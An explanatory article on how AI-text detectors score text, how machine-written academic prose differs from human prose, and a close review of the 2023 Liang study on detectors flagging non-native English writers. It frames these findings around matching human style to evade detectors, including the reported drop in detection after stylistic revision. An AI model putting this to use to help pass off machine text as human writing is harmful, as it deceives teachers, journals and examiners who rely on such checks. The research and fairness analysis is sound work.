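# Matching human academic style to defeat AI-text detectors, and the cost to non-native English writers

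## What does an AI-text detector measure?

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, using only the text itself. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Detectors spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and teachers, examination boards and journals now run them on essays, test answers and manuscripts. Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram are among the better-known products.

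AI-text detectors look for linguistic and stylistic traces of machine writing. A plagiarism checker instead compares a submission with a database of existing texts and produces matches that a reader can inspect. That method is poorly suited to machine-written essays because, as Hao (2026) points out in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, they usually have no close match in any database. In ordinary use, a detector also receives only the text, without the prompt. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) therefore removed the questions from the question-and-answer pairs they used to build their benchmark in *Detecting the Machine*.

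An AI-text detector infers authorship only from style, meaning the choice and arrangement of words. The same author's style can vary, since a person can revise a draft or hire an editor and a model can write in more than one style, and these changes in wording can change the detector's output.

(Watermarking is a separate technique. There the developer of a language model plants a statistical signature in the text during generation, and matching software looks for it later. It needs the developer's cooperation, and a missing watermark is no proof of a human author.)

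### Tokens, perplexity and burstiness

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detection with proprietary models, gives an example in which the text so far is "President". The model assigns a probability of 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden" and 0.11 to "Donald", with the rest spread over the other tokens.

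A program generates text by picking a token from this distribution, adding it to the text and repeating the process. To score an existing text, it instead runs the text through the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token.

Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all tokens before it) )

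Here N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose the model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms are about −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386. Their average is −1.04, so the perplexity is the exponential of 1.04, or about 2.83. A text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 2.83 would have the same perplexity. If the model had given every token a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1, the lowest possible.

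Many papers leave out the last step and use the logarithm of perplexity, here 1.04. Perplexity and its logarithm always rank texts in the same order, so either can be used. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) calls the logarithm "entropy". That term is ambiguous, because other papers use it for the spread of the model's predictions at each position, regardless of which token the writer chose.

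Models generate text by favouring probable tokens, so their output tends to have low perplexity when scored by similar models. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) offers the hypothesis that a model reflects how people write collectively, while an individual writer chooses words for a meaning and an occasion, without regard to the statistics. These are tendencies, and exceptions are easy to find. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the Declaration of Independence as an example of a human document on which perplexity-based detection fails. Its perplexity is very low because it appears many times in models' training data.

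Perplexity also depends on the model used to calculate it. Tian warns that it has no absolute scale in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, the original public account of how GPTZero worked. A detector's operator seldom knows which model might have written a text, and often couldn't get that model's probabilities anyway, so the operator scores the text with a substitute model. For years the substitute was commonly GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

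Burstiness is how much perplexity varies over a document. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) describes the usual calculation, the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities. Suppose one text has three sentences with perplexities of 20, 22 and 24, and another has three with 10, 22 and 34. Both average 22, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 12 for the second. The measure is based on the idea that people mix plain sentences with odd ones, whereas a model applies one rule throughout, so the perplexity of its sentences varies less.

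Popular explanations of detectors still tend to cover only perplexity and burstiness, and are out of date for some products. GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* says the company stopped using both in autumn 2023, when it moved to a deep-learning system.

### Two families of detector

Detectors fall into two broad families. Likelihood-based detectors score a text using the probabilities that a language model assigns to its words. Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. Researchers often call the likelihood-based detectors "zero-shot" because they need no such examples. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) notes that a drawback of likelihood-based detectors is that their scores do not show which properties of a text set it apart from human writing.

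Likelihood-based detectors fall into two groups that can behave quite differently on the same texts, so *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) treats them separately.

The older branch of detectors uses raw probability measures, such as perplexity, the average log-probability of the tokens, and the tokens' average rank. A token's rank is its position in the model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least likely. All of these in effect measure how predictable the text is.

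Predictability depends on the subject as well as the author. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) calls this the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain word combinations that look very improbable without the request. Its perplexity is therefore high, and a detector that uses perplexity alone will classify it as human. A text that continues "1, 2, 3" with "4, 5, 6" has low perplexity no matter who wrote it, so the same detector will classify it as machine-written even when a person wrote it.

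Newer detectors try to correct for this by comparing the probability of the chosen token with the probability one would expect at that point in the text.

Fast-DetectGPT does so within a single passage. Its predecessor, DetectGPT, made about a hundred slightly reworded copies of a text and checked whether they were less probable than the original, which is what one expects if a machine wrote the original. That was slow. Fast-DetectGPT keeps the text fixed and, at each position, draws alternative tokens from a model's predictions for that position. It then computes

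score = (log-probability of the text − average log-probability of the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation of the alternatives

A score near zero means that the writer's choices were about as probable as random draws from the model. A clearly positive score means that the writer tended to choose more probable tokens than that, which the method treats as a sign of machine authorship. *FIBER* (2026), a system that combines evidence from several detectors, still uses the Fast-DetectGPT score as its primary signal.

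Binoculars, a method by Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models, an "observer" and a "performer". It computes the log-perplexity of the text under the observer, then the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable the performer's next-token predictions are, on average, under the observer. The score is the first number divided by the second, and a low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. The denominator estimates how surprising any machine's text would be in this context, so an unexpected topic, such as a capybara, raises both numbers and its effect roughly cancels out.

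The four-token text from above shows how far the branches can diverge. Imagine it in two situations. In the first, the model had only three candidates at each position, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. In the second, the chosen tokens have the same probabilities as before, but the model had spread all the remaining probability over dozens of rare tokens at 0.01 each. (For the last column, assume that the observer and the performer make identical predictions.)

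| Situation | Perplexity | Fast-DetectGPT score | Binoculars score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few, similar candidates | 2.83 | 0 | 1.0 |
| One strong candidate among many weak ones | 2.83 | 2.6 | 0.32 |

Perplexity does not distinguish the two situations, but both comparison methods do. They rate the second, where the writer chose the most likely token every time, as more machine-like. Four tokens are far too few for a reliable verdict.

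Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both require the user to choose the models that do the scoring, so two people who say they used Binoculars may have used different detectors. *SPADE* (2026), for instance, runs each method with three pairs of models, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families.

To build a trained classifier, developers collect texts of known origin, label them "human" or "AI", and use a learning algorithm to find what distinguishes the two groups. In the simpler version, people decide in advance which features the algorithm gets, such as word counts, punctuation or sentence length. Perplexity can be one of these features, so the two families of detectors overlap somewhat. In the end-to-end version, developers take a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa and adjust it on the labelled texts, without any list of features. According to Hao, feature-based classifiers are easier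 to inspect and tend to carry over better to new topics, while end-to-end classifiers are usually somewhat more accurate on familiar material but are largely black boxes.

A classifier can learn only from the differences between the human and machine texts in its training data, so the choice of data is central to the method. If all the human texts were restaurant reviews and all the machine texts were essays, the classifier would learn to detect essays. Pangram's developers therefore pair human documents with "synthetic mirrors", machine texts that closely match their content. They also run a first version of the classifier over a large pool of human writing and add the documents it wrongly flags, with mirrors, to the next round of training. This removes differences of topic but intentionally leaves differences of style, which the classifier is supposed to pick up.

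### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Every type of detector gives a text a score. The detector flags the text as AI-written if the score is above a threshold, though some methods reverse this. Binoculars, for example, flags texts that score below its threshold, which its developers set at 0.901. To compare 13 detectors, Park and colleagues converted every raw score to a scale from 0 to 1, on which higher means more AI-like, and applied a threshold of 0.5 throughout. This makes the detectors easier to compare, but the resulting error rates depend partly on the conversion.

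Users easily misread a detector's score. GPTZero states that its probability score is not the percentage of a document that AI wrote, whereas *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines Turnitin's percentage as the amount of qualifying text that likely came from a language model. A score of 50% from a two-way classifier might mean that AI certainly wrote half the document, or that the whole document is equally likely to be human or AI writing. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, give this ambiguity as a reason for their third category, "Mixed", alongside "Human" and "AI".

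Hans and colleagues state that their score estimates how likely it is that a similar language model could have produced the text, which is a different question from whether one did.

Two rates describe how often a detector is wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI-written. The false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it does not flag.

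Suppose a detector scores five human texts at 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70, and five machine texts at 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. If it flags every text that scores above 0.5, it wrongly flags one human text and misses one machine text, so its false-positive and false-negative rates are both 20%. At a threshold of 0.8, it flags no human texts but misses three machine texts, a false-negative rate of 60%. At 0.35, it catches every machine text but wrongly flags two human texts, a false-positive rate of 40%. As long as the two groups of scores overlap, no threshold brings both rates to zero.

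So a false-positive rate means little without the false-negative rate at the same threshold, and a vendor can improve either one by moving the threshold. One way researchers get round this is to fix the false-positive rate, often at 1%, and report the share of machine texts the detector then catches. Adam and colleagues do this because, they argue, false positives have serious consequences for writers. Another is to report the AUC, or area under the curve, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. In the example it is 0.88, because the machine text has the higher score in 22 of the 25 possible pairs. The AUC alone is little help in estimating how many people a detector would wrongly flag at the threshold a school uses.

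### Three measures of style

Three terms from linguistics describe the differences in style that bear on these scores.

Lexical diversity is how varied a text's vocabulary is. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words (a "token" here is a whole word). "The cat saw the dog and the dog saw the cat" has eleven words, five of them different, so its ratio is 0.45. The ratio falls as texts get longer because words like "the" recur, so comparisons are fair only between texts of similar length. Vocabulary became central to the fairness debate after Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that detectors often flagged essays by non-native English writers.

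Syntactic complexity is how long and elaborate the sentences and phrases are. "The sample was small. The test failed." is simple. "Because the sample, which came from a single school, was small, the test failed" is more complex because it has fourteen words and puts one clause inside another. Some detectors measure this only crudely. The feature-based classifiers of Baidya and colleagues use variation in sentence length, along with the type-token ratio and counts of hedging words, connecting words and contractions.

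Register is the variety of language that suits a setting. A scientist might tell a colleague in a chat that "the numbers are way off" and write in the article that "the estimates deviate substantially from the observed values". A detector can score these sentences differently, even though the same person wrote both about the same result.

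## How does machine-written academic prose differ from human academic prose?

Corpus linguists, who count features in large collections of texts, have found that academic prose mostly lacks the heavy use of subordinate clauses (dependent clauses, often beginning with "because", "when" or "which") that it is known for. Biber and Gray (2011) cite linguists from the 1960s to the 1990s who described academic prose as having long sentences full of these clauses. *Should we use characteristics of conversation to measure grammatical complexity* (Biber, Gray and Poonpon, 2011) compared 28 grammatical features in research articles and in conversation. Most kinds of subordination were more common in conversation. The complexity of research articles was in their noun phrases, meaning a noun together with everything that modifies it.

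Here is the same (invented) finding in both forms:

- Clauses: "When nurses work at night, they sleep less, and because they sleep less they make more mistakes when they give patients drugs."
- Noun phrases: "Sleep loss among night-shift nurses is a cause of higher medication error rates."

The noun-phrase version has 13 words and one verb, against 22 words and five verbs in the other version. It is denser, and the reader has to work out who makes the errors. *Comparing theory-based models of grammatical complexity in student writing* found that noun-modifying phrases and dependent clauses also form separate groups of features in writing by university students, both native and non-native English writers. A measure that counts only clauses or words per sentence will therefore miss much of what makes a research article complex.

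### Grammar

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took thousands of human texts from six genres, ranging from academic articles to film scripts, and cut two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. Six models read the first chunk and continued it in the same style. The researchers then compared each continuation with what the human author had actually written next, using 66 grammatical and lexical features. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

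| Feature | Invented example | GPT-4o's rate relative to human text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present participial clause | "Fearing side effects, the team stopped the trial" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That the dose mattered surprised the team" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "reduction", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "safety and efficacy" | 1.9 times |
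| Passive without an agent | "The dose was reduced" | about half |

These ratios pool all six genres, so a model that wrote film dialogue like a journal article would raise the ratio for nominalisations even if its journal articles were normal. Human academics already use many nominalisations, so the excess in academic prose is probably smaller than the excess shown in the table. The patterns also carried over poorly to a new genre, as Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers were significantly less accurate on abstracts of scientific preprints.

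*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveyed 44 studies and also found broad agreement that machine text contains more nouns, along with more determiners and prepositions and a more impersonal style. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because 25 of the 44 used GPT-3.5 and only 15 used models from more than one family.

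Pronouns fit the same pattern. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when models made only minimal edits to existing essays, they cut pronouns by 31–56%, whereas people who revised the essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. A personal voice is normal in essays, so the models' edits pushed them towards an academic register.

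There is little consensus on whether sentences are longer or shorter on average in machine text than in human text, but two studies in the survey found that their length varies less. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* found that sentences from six models clustered between 10 and 30 tokens, while human journalists wrote long sentences more often.

Findings on passives and hedging conflict, so it makes little sense to speak of a single machine habit. The table shows a low rate of passives in machine text, but *"It is important to consult" a linguist* cites earlier work that found more passives in machine text than in human text. One study in the survey found that machine text had fewer modal expressions and other markers of how certain the writer is. But Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more softeners such as "barely" and "nearly" than people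 did, while every version of Meta's Llama 3 used fewer.

### Vocabulary

Almost all the studies in the survey that measured lexical diversity found less of it in machine text. The exceptions may reflect newer models or other tasks. In one study, GPT-3.5 scored below the human writers and GPT-4 above them. *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, which covers creative tasks, also found more diversity in machine text. In its largest group of texts, the models scored 191 and the human writers 97 on MTLD, which measures how many words a text runs on average before its vocabulary becomes repetitive.

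The most relevant evidence on academic prose comes from Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*. They had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from computational linguistics papers that predate ChatGPT. The improved passages had longer and more complex words but lower lexical diversity. An editor who changes every "use" to "utilize", for example, makes the words longer without adding variety. They saw the same shift in published papers, where "use" and "then" became less common after ChatGPT while "utilize" and "subsequently" became more common.

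Repetition can also occur across texts, which measures applied to one text at a time will not detect. A single output could score well on lexical diversity even if its words and phrases recur in many others. In the large corpora behind *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), the phrase "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the machine texts and 870 times in the human ones. In the experiment by Reinhart and colleagues, GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and the word appeared in 23% of its outputs.

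*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) searched 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that appeared more often than expected. It extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted and "underscores" almost 14 times. The ratio is small for common words even when the increase is large. The share of abstracts containing "potential", for example, was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted. The study found 454 excess words in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. Nearly all the pandemic words were content words, such as "remdesivir", whereas 379 of the 2024 words were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs.

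By combining such words, Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had gone through a language model. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a tighter bound. Let q be the share of papers that contain a given word, and β the share whose authors used a model. Then

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_model

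where p_human and p_model are the shares containing the word among papers written without and with a model. Solving for β gives

β = (q − p_human) ÷ (p_model − p_human)

The older trend gives an estimate of p_human. Nobody can observe p_model, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − p_human) ÷ (1 − p_human). In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these" (q), while the older trend predicted 33% (p_human), so β was at least 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or about 25%.

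One word gives a weak bound, so Holzwarth and colleagues used sets of marker words, chosen to make the bound as tight as possible. For full papers, the estimate reached 89% in December 2025, counting any paper with signs of a model in any of its main sections, however small the edit. In random samples of 255 words, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections. These estimates assume that the pre-ChatGPT trend is still a fair guide to human habits three years later, but people may have begun to copy or avoid the words that models use unusually often.

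Researchers can no longer assume that a recent biomedical paper was written without a model's help, so a clean baseline of human writing has to come from before 2023. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated model use at 72% for papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and 37% for papers from countries where most people are. Papers from the first group used the marker words much less often than papers from the second before 2023, but at nearly the same rate by 2025.

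### The structure of an argument

Machine-written and human academic prose also differ in how they build an argument. Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026), in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, studied the introductions of 76 published articles in applied linguistics. They used a standard scheme by the linguist John Swales, which divides an introduction into three "moves": establishing a territory (showing that the topic matters and what others have found), opening a niche in it (identifying a gap) and occupying the niche with the present study. The three moves contain ten smaller steps in total.

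GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 wrote new introductions for the same papers. Each model received the paper's content and details of the works cited in the original introduction, and aimed for the original's length. Each wrote two introductions per paper, one with Swales's definitions and one without, for a total of 608. A ChatGPT-based annotator then labelled the steps in every introduction, with 92% of the accuracy of trained human annotators.

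The human authors used an average of 5.3 of the ten steps in their introductions, while the models averaged between 6.1 and 7.4. The human authors left out an entire move in 28% of their introductions, whereas the models usually covered all three. Of the human introductions, 46% began by saying how important the topic is, compared with 58–84% of the machine-written ones. A few human authors opened with their own study, which no model did in 608 attempts.

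Giving the models Swales's definitions made their introductions more rigid. GPT-5.5 went from 18 different move sequences in its 76 introductions to 9, while the human authors used 36. Without the definitions, Qwen used 35, almost as many as the human authors, but it returned to an earlier move in 95% of its introductions, compared with 66% for the human authors.

A student from outside the project read 120 introductions blind, half of them by Claude, and classified 90% correctly, mostly by their structure. The student had read a summary of the models' habits beforehand, so the result is weak evidence of how well an ordinary reader would do. The sample is also small and comes from one field, and conventions for introductions vary between fields.

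### Where the style comes from

Developers first train a base language model to predict text from a huge collection. They then post-train it, using example answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable solutions, to make it a useful assistant. Much of the recognisable style seems to come from post-training. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3 used most grammatical features at close to human rates, while the post-trained versions deviated much more from those rates. Model size made little difference.

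Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models that continued the same human openings in five genres, including scientific abstracts. For each word in a text, they found the longest run of words that starts there and also appears in a large collection of public text from before 2023, then averaged the lengths of these runs. Human continuations had the highest average in every genre, followed by base models and then post-trained models. The comparison between the two kinds of model is more reliable, because some of the human texts may be in the collection, which would inflate the human score. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained texts and 9.2% of the base-model texts.

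It is less clear which part of post-training is responsible. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, suspect that training on mathematics and code rewards compression, because a correct answer earns the reward however hard it is to read. They tested this idea by penalising a small model for length as it turned structured data into sentences. The model learned to prefer shorter wordings, for example by dropping an optional "that", even in some constructions that this training did not include. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but not that commercial models got their style this way.

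### Matching is different from adding complexity

Suppose human papers in some field contain between 30 and 50 nominalisations per thousand words, with an average of 40. A model that always produces 80 writes more complex prose than humans do, but resembles their writing less than a model that produces 45. A model that produces 40 every time matches the human average but not the variation. To match human prose, a set of texts needs the same averages, variation and combinations of features.

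*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the average difference between model and human text by how much consecutive chunks of human text differ from each other, and it treats output that is much more uniform than human writing as a failed imitation. Human writing can also become more uniform. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that linguistic complexity became less varied across online platforms after ChatGPT launched.

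If current models' default prose is already more ornate than that of human academics, adding complexity would move it further from the human norm. The default probably is more ornate in word choice, judging by the longer words in Miletić and Falk's improved passages and the excess verbs in biomedical abstracts, though much of that evidence comes from older models. For grammar, nobody seems to have directly compared current models with human academics. Clark and colleagues come closest, with nine models that include Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All nine used more rare word combinations than human writers, and more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that normally need a living one ("the function swallows the error"). In chat, most also stacked more nouns. But the human texts were film subtitles, programming forums, student essays and Wikipedia, and research articles are much denser. The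 default style can also change between releases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text hard to read.

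## What did Liang and colleagues report in 2023?

Much of the debate about detectors and non-native English writers goes back to a short Stanford study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran essays by native and non-native English writers through seven detectors, which flagged most of the non-native writers' essays and very few of the native writers'. They then had ChatGPT reword the essays, and also tested texts that ChatGPT had written from scratch.

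Liang and colleagues tested the March 15, 2023 versions of Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and a detector from OpenAI. ChatGPT had been released three and a half months earlier, so the results apply to an early generation of detectors. GPTZero, for example, changed its method that autumn.

The study came out as a preprint in the spring, and the journal *Patterns* published a revised version on July 10. The publisher's press release, carried in Scimex's *GPT detectors can be biased against non-native English writers*, calls the journal version a "peer-reviewed opinion paper". The two versions' figures differ slightly. The average false-positive rate for the non-native group is 61.22% in the preprint and 61.3% in the journal. Newspapers picked up the journal figure, for example in Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English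 speakers'* (2023). For the other group, the preprint gives 5.19%, while Al Ali and colleagues cite the journal version for 5.1%. Liang's doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2026), returns to the preprint's figures.

### Which essays the detectors flagged

For the non-native group, Liang and colleagues collected 91 Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) essays from a Chinese educational forum. All date from 2020 or earlier, so people almost certainly wrote them. The comparison group was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14 years old, from a 2012 automated essay scoring competition's data.

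The seven detectors gave 637 verdicts on the TOEFL essays and 616 on the American ones. Their average error rates of 61.22% and 5.19% correspond to 390 and 32 wrong verdicts. tidymodels' *Are GPT detectors fair?*, a tutorial from a statistical software project, reanalyses the released data and also finds 390 wrong verdicts on the TOEFL essays.

All seven detectors did much worse on the TOEFL essays. In tidymodels' comparison of these essays with all the other human texts in the study, the gap was smallest for Crossplag, at 46 percentage points, and was 71 points for Originality.AI. Al Ali and colleagues report that even the detector with the lowest false-positive rate flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays.

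All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays (20%), and at least one detector flagged 89. So a teacher who ran each essay through all seven and acted on any flag would have accused almost every writer. Waiting for all seven to agree would still have led the teacher to accuse a fifth of them.

Eighteen is far more than one would expect if the detectors had made their mistakes independently. The chance of all seven flagging an essay would then be at most 0.6122 to the seventh power, or 3.2%, which is about three essays out of 91. Some essays evidently had something that set off all the detectors, so a flag from a second or third detector did little to confirm the first.

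Liang and colleagues suspected that the 18 essays were flagged because of their low perplexity. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and found that it was significantly lower for these essays than for the other 73 (p < 0.0001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work). Since both sets are TOEFL essays, age and nationality are unlikely to explain the difference. The result is less informative about any detector that relied on GPT-2's probabilities, because such a detector flags low-perplexity texts by design.

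The samples are small, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference between the TOEFL and American essays. For a single detector that flagged 61% of 91 essays, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 51% to 71%, far above 5%. A bigger problem is that the two groups differ in many ways besides their first language. One group took an exam in a foreign language, while the other group were schoolchildren writing for a different purpose. All the TOEFL essays also came from a single website, and Liang and colleagues do not report how proficient the writers were.

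Labeling the eighth-graders "native" English writers is an assumption. *AI-Detectors Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), calls them "U.S.-born", but the study does not, and many American schoolchildren speak another language at home.

Al Ali and colleagues found that mistakes in Czech essays made the text less predictable to a language model, and so raised its perplexity. If the same holds in English, spelling mistakes may also have kept some of the American children's essays from being flagged.

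The released data allow a partial check of this, because they include two sets of human texts by older writers: 70 American college admission essays, taken from advice websites, and 145 project abstracts from a Stanford course on language processing. These texts and the eighth-graders' essays received 1,831 verdicts in total, of which tidymodels counted 59 as wrong. Excluding the eighth-graders' essays, which received 32 of the wrong verdicts, leaves 27 wrong out of 1,215, or about 2%. The detectors therefore rarely flagged polished prose by adults either, so bad spelling can't fully explain the low rate among the American texts.

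These texts also complicate the explanation by first language. The data label all of them "native", but Couch, in *Package 'detectors'*, the documentation for the released data, warns that the label is coarse and may cover people who do not write natively in English. A Stanford computer science course probably included such people. If many of the abstracts had non-native authors, a non-native background was not enough to get a text flagged, and the deciding factor was closer to proficiency, or to the kind of prose people write in a TOEFL exam. The study cannot separate these explanations because it has no group of native English speakers who sat the same exam.

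Couch notes that the verdicts come from a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's estimated probability of AI authorship. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false positives, but some essays would still have been flagged. Sapling, for instance, gave one of the TOEFL essays a probability of 0.999994.

### Rewording the essays in both directions

To test whether word choice was responsible, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT reword both sets of essays. It enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays to make it more like a native speaker's, and simplified the vocabulary of the American essays to make it more like a non-native writer's. The researchers then ran the new versions through the seven detectors.

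| Essays | Change in vocabulary | Average share flagged before | Average share flagged after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 91 TOEFL essays | Richer | 61.22% | 11.77% |
| 88 US eighth-grade essays | Simpler | 5.19% | 56.65% |

After the essays were reworded, the rates at which the two groups were flagged nearly swapped. Only one reworded TOEFL essay was still flagged by all seven detectors, down from 18. As the hypothesis predicts, perplexity rose in the TOEFL essays and fell in the American ones.

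This is better evidence than the group comparison because each essay serves as its own control. The original gap could be due to age, the exam or the website the essays came from. Rewording an essay changes none of these, nor its original writer or question, so any change in the verdict must come from the change in the text.

The kind of rewording must matter, because ChatGPT's rewriting raised the share of American essays flagged but cut the share of TOEFL essays flagged by four fifths. If the researchers had reworded only the American essays, the obvious explanation for the rise would be that the detectors had correctly picked up a language model's rewriting. That explanation cannot account for the fall among the TOEFL essays, which ChatGPT also rewrote.

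That objection raises a question about the right-hand column of the table. Liang and colleagues treat 11.77% and 56.65% as rates of misclassification, as though the reworded essays were still human writing. But an essay with ChatGPT's choice of words could equally be called partly machine-written, in which case a flag is not clearly a mistake. The released data seem to be labelled on this second view. They contain 3,717 verdicts on texts labelled "AI", which is exactly seven for each of the 531 texts that ChatGPT either wrote or reworded in the study, including the 179 reworded human essays. A flag on a reworded TOEFL essay is therefore an error in the paper but apparently a success in the data set. The change in the scores is the same on either view, but the term "false-positive" fits the original essays better than the reworded ones.

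A second weakness is that a language model asked to change an essay's vocabulary will usually change other things too. It may correct the grammar, merge sentences or smooth transitions. The study has no control condition in which ChatGPT rewrote the essays without making the vocabulary richer or simpler, and none in which a human editor changed only the words. It also does not report lexical diversity before and after the rewriting, so perplexity is the only evidence of how the texts changed. The preprint is also unclear about which model reworded the essays. The results section names ChatGPT and the discussion names GPT-4, while the methods section of Liang's dissertation names ChatGPT 3.5.

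These side effects are a bigger problem for the American essays. Correcting a child's spelling probably lowers perplexity, and so does simplifying the vocabulary, so nobody can tell from the results how much each contributed. In the TOEFL essays, corrections should have lowered perplexity while richer vocabulary raised it. Perplexity rose, so something outweighed the corrections, and word choice is the most plausible explanation. The American results are also limited because the simplified essays reflect how ChatGPT imitates a non-native speaker's writing, which may be a caricature.

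Rewording also did not close the gap completely. The improved TOEFL essays were still flagged 11.77% of the time, more than twice the rate for the original American essays.

### Machine-written essays and abstracts

If detectors flag human essays because their wording is predictable, making machine text less predictable should help it pass. Liang and colleagues tested this on two kinds of text.

First, they had ChatGPT answer seven standard questions for American college applications, ten times each. Only 31 of the 70 responses were usable essays, in part because ChatGPT sometimes replied that it had no personal background to write about. Detection rates for these reached 100%. When the researchers had ChatGPT revise the essays into a more elevated style, no detector caught more than 13% of them.

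For the second test, ChatGPT wrote 145 scientific abstracts of about 120 words, each from only the title of a student project in the Stanford course. The detectors caught up to 68% of them, and up to 28% after a similar revision of style. The revision significantly raised perplexity in both tests (p < 10⁻¹⁴ for the essays and p < 10⁻³⁰ for the abstracts).

"Up to" means that the figure is for the most successful of the seven detectors, and the text does not give an average. If three detectors caught 100%, 50% and 10% of some machine essays before a revision, and 13%, 10% and 8% after it, detection would have fallen "from up to 100% to up to 13%". But the average would have fallen only from 53% to 10%, and the third detector's rate would have hardly changed, because it caught almost nothing to begin with.

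The figure after the revision is more informative because it is a maximum, meaning that none of the seven detectors caught more than about 4 of the 31 revised essays. The figure before the revision shows only that at least one detector caught all the unrevised essays. In one passage, the preprint drops the qualifier and describes a fall "from 100% to 13%", which reads like an average. The journal version, as Rappler quotes it, says detection rates "plummeted to near zero".

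Even before any revision, the machine-written abstracts were harder to detect than the machine-written admission essays, and the best detector missed about a third of them. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to the abstracts' slightly higher perplexity. Length may also have contributed, since 120 words give a detector little text to analyze.

The detectors flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays, which people had written, but at most 13% of the essays that ChatGPT had both written and revised. The comparison is rough because the genres differ, but it suggests that moving the threshold would mostly have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

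### Perplexity in research abstracts

Exam essays are only one kind of non-native writing, so Liang and colleagues also checked whether professional researchers' writing shows the same pattern. They took 1,574 papers accepted for the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The papers predate ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, because authors had to submit by September 28 and respond to reviewers by November 18. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than those by authors based in English-speaking countries (p = 0.035).

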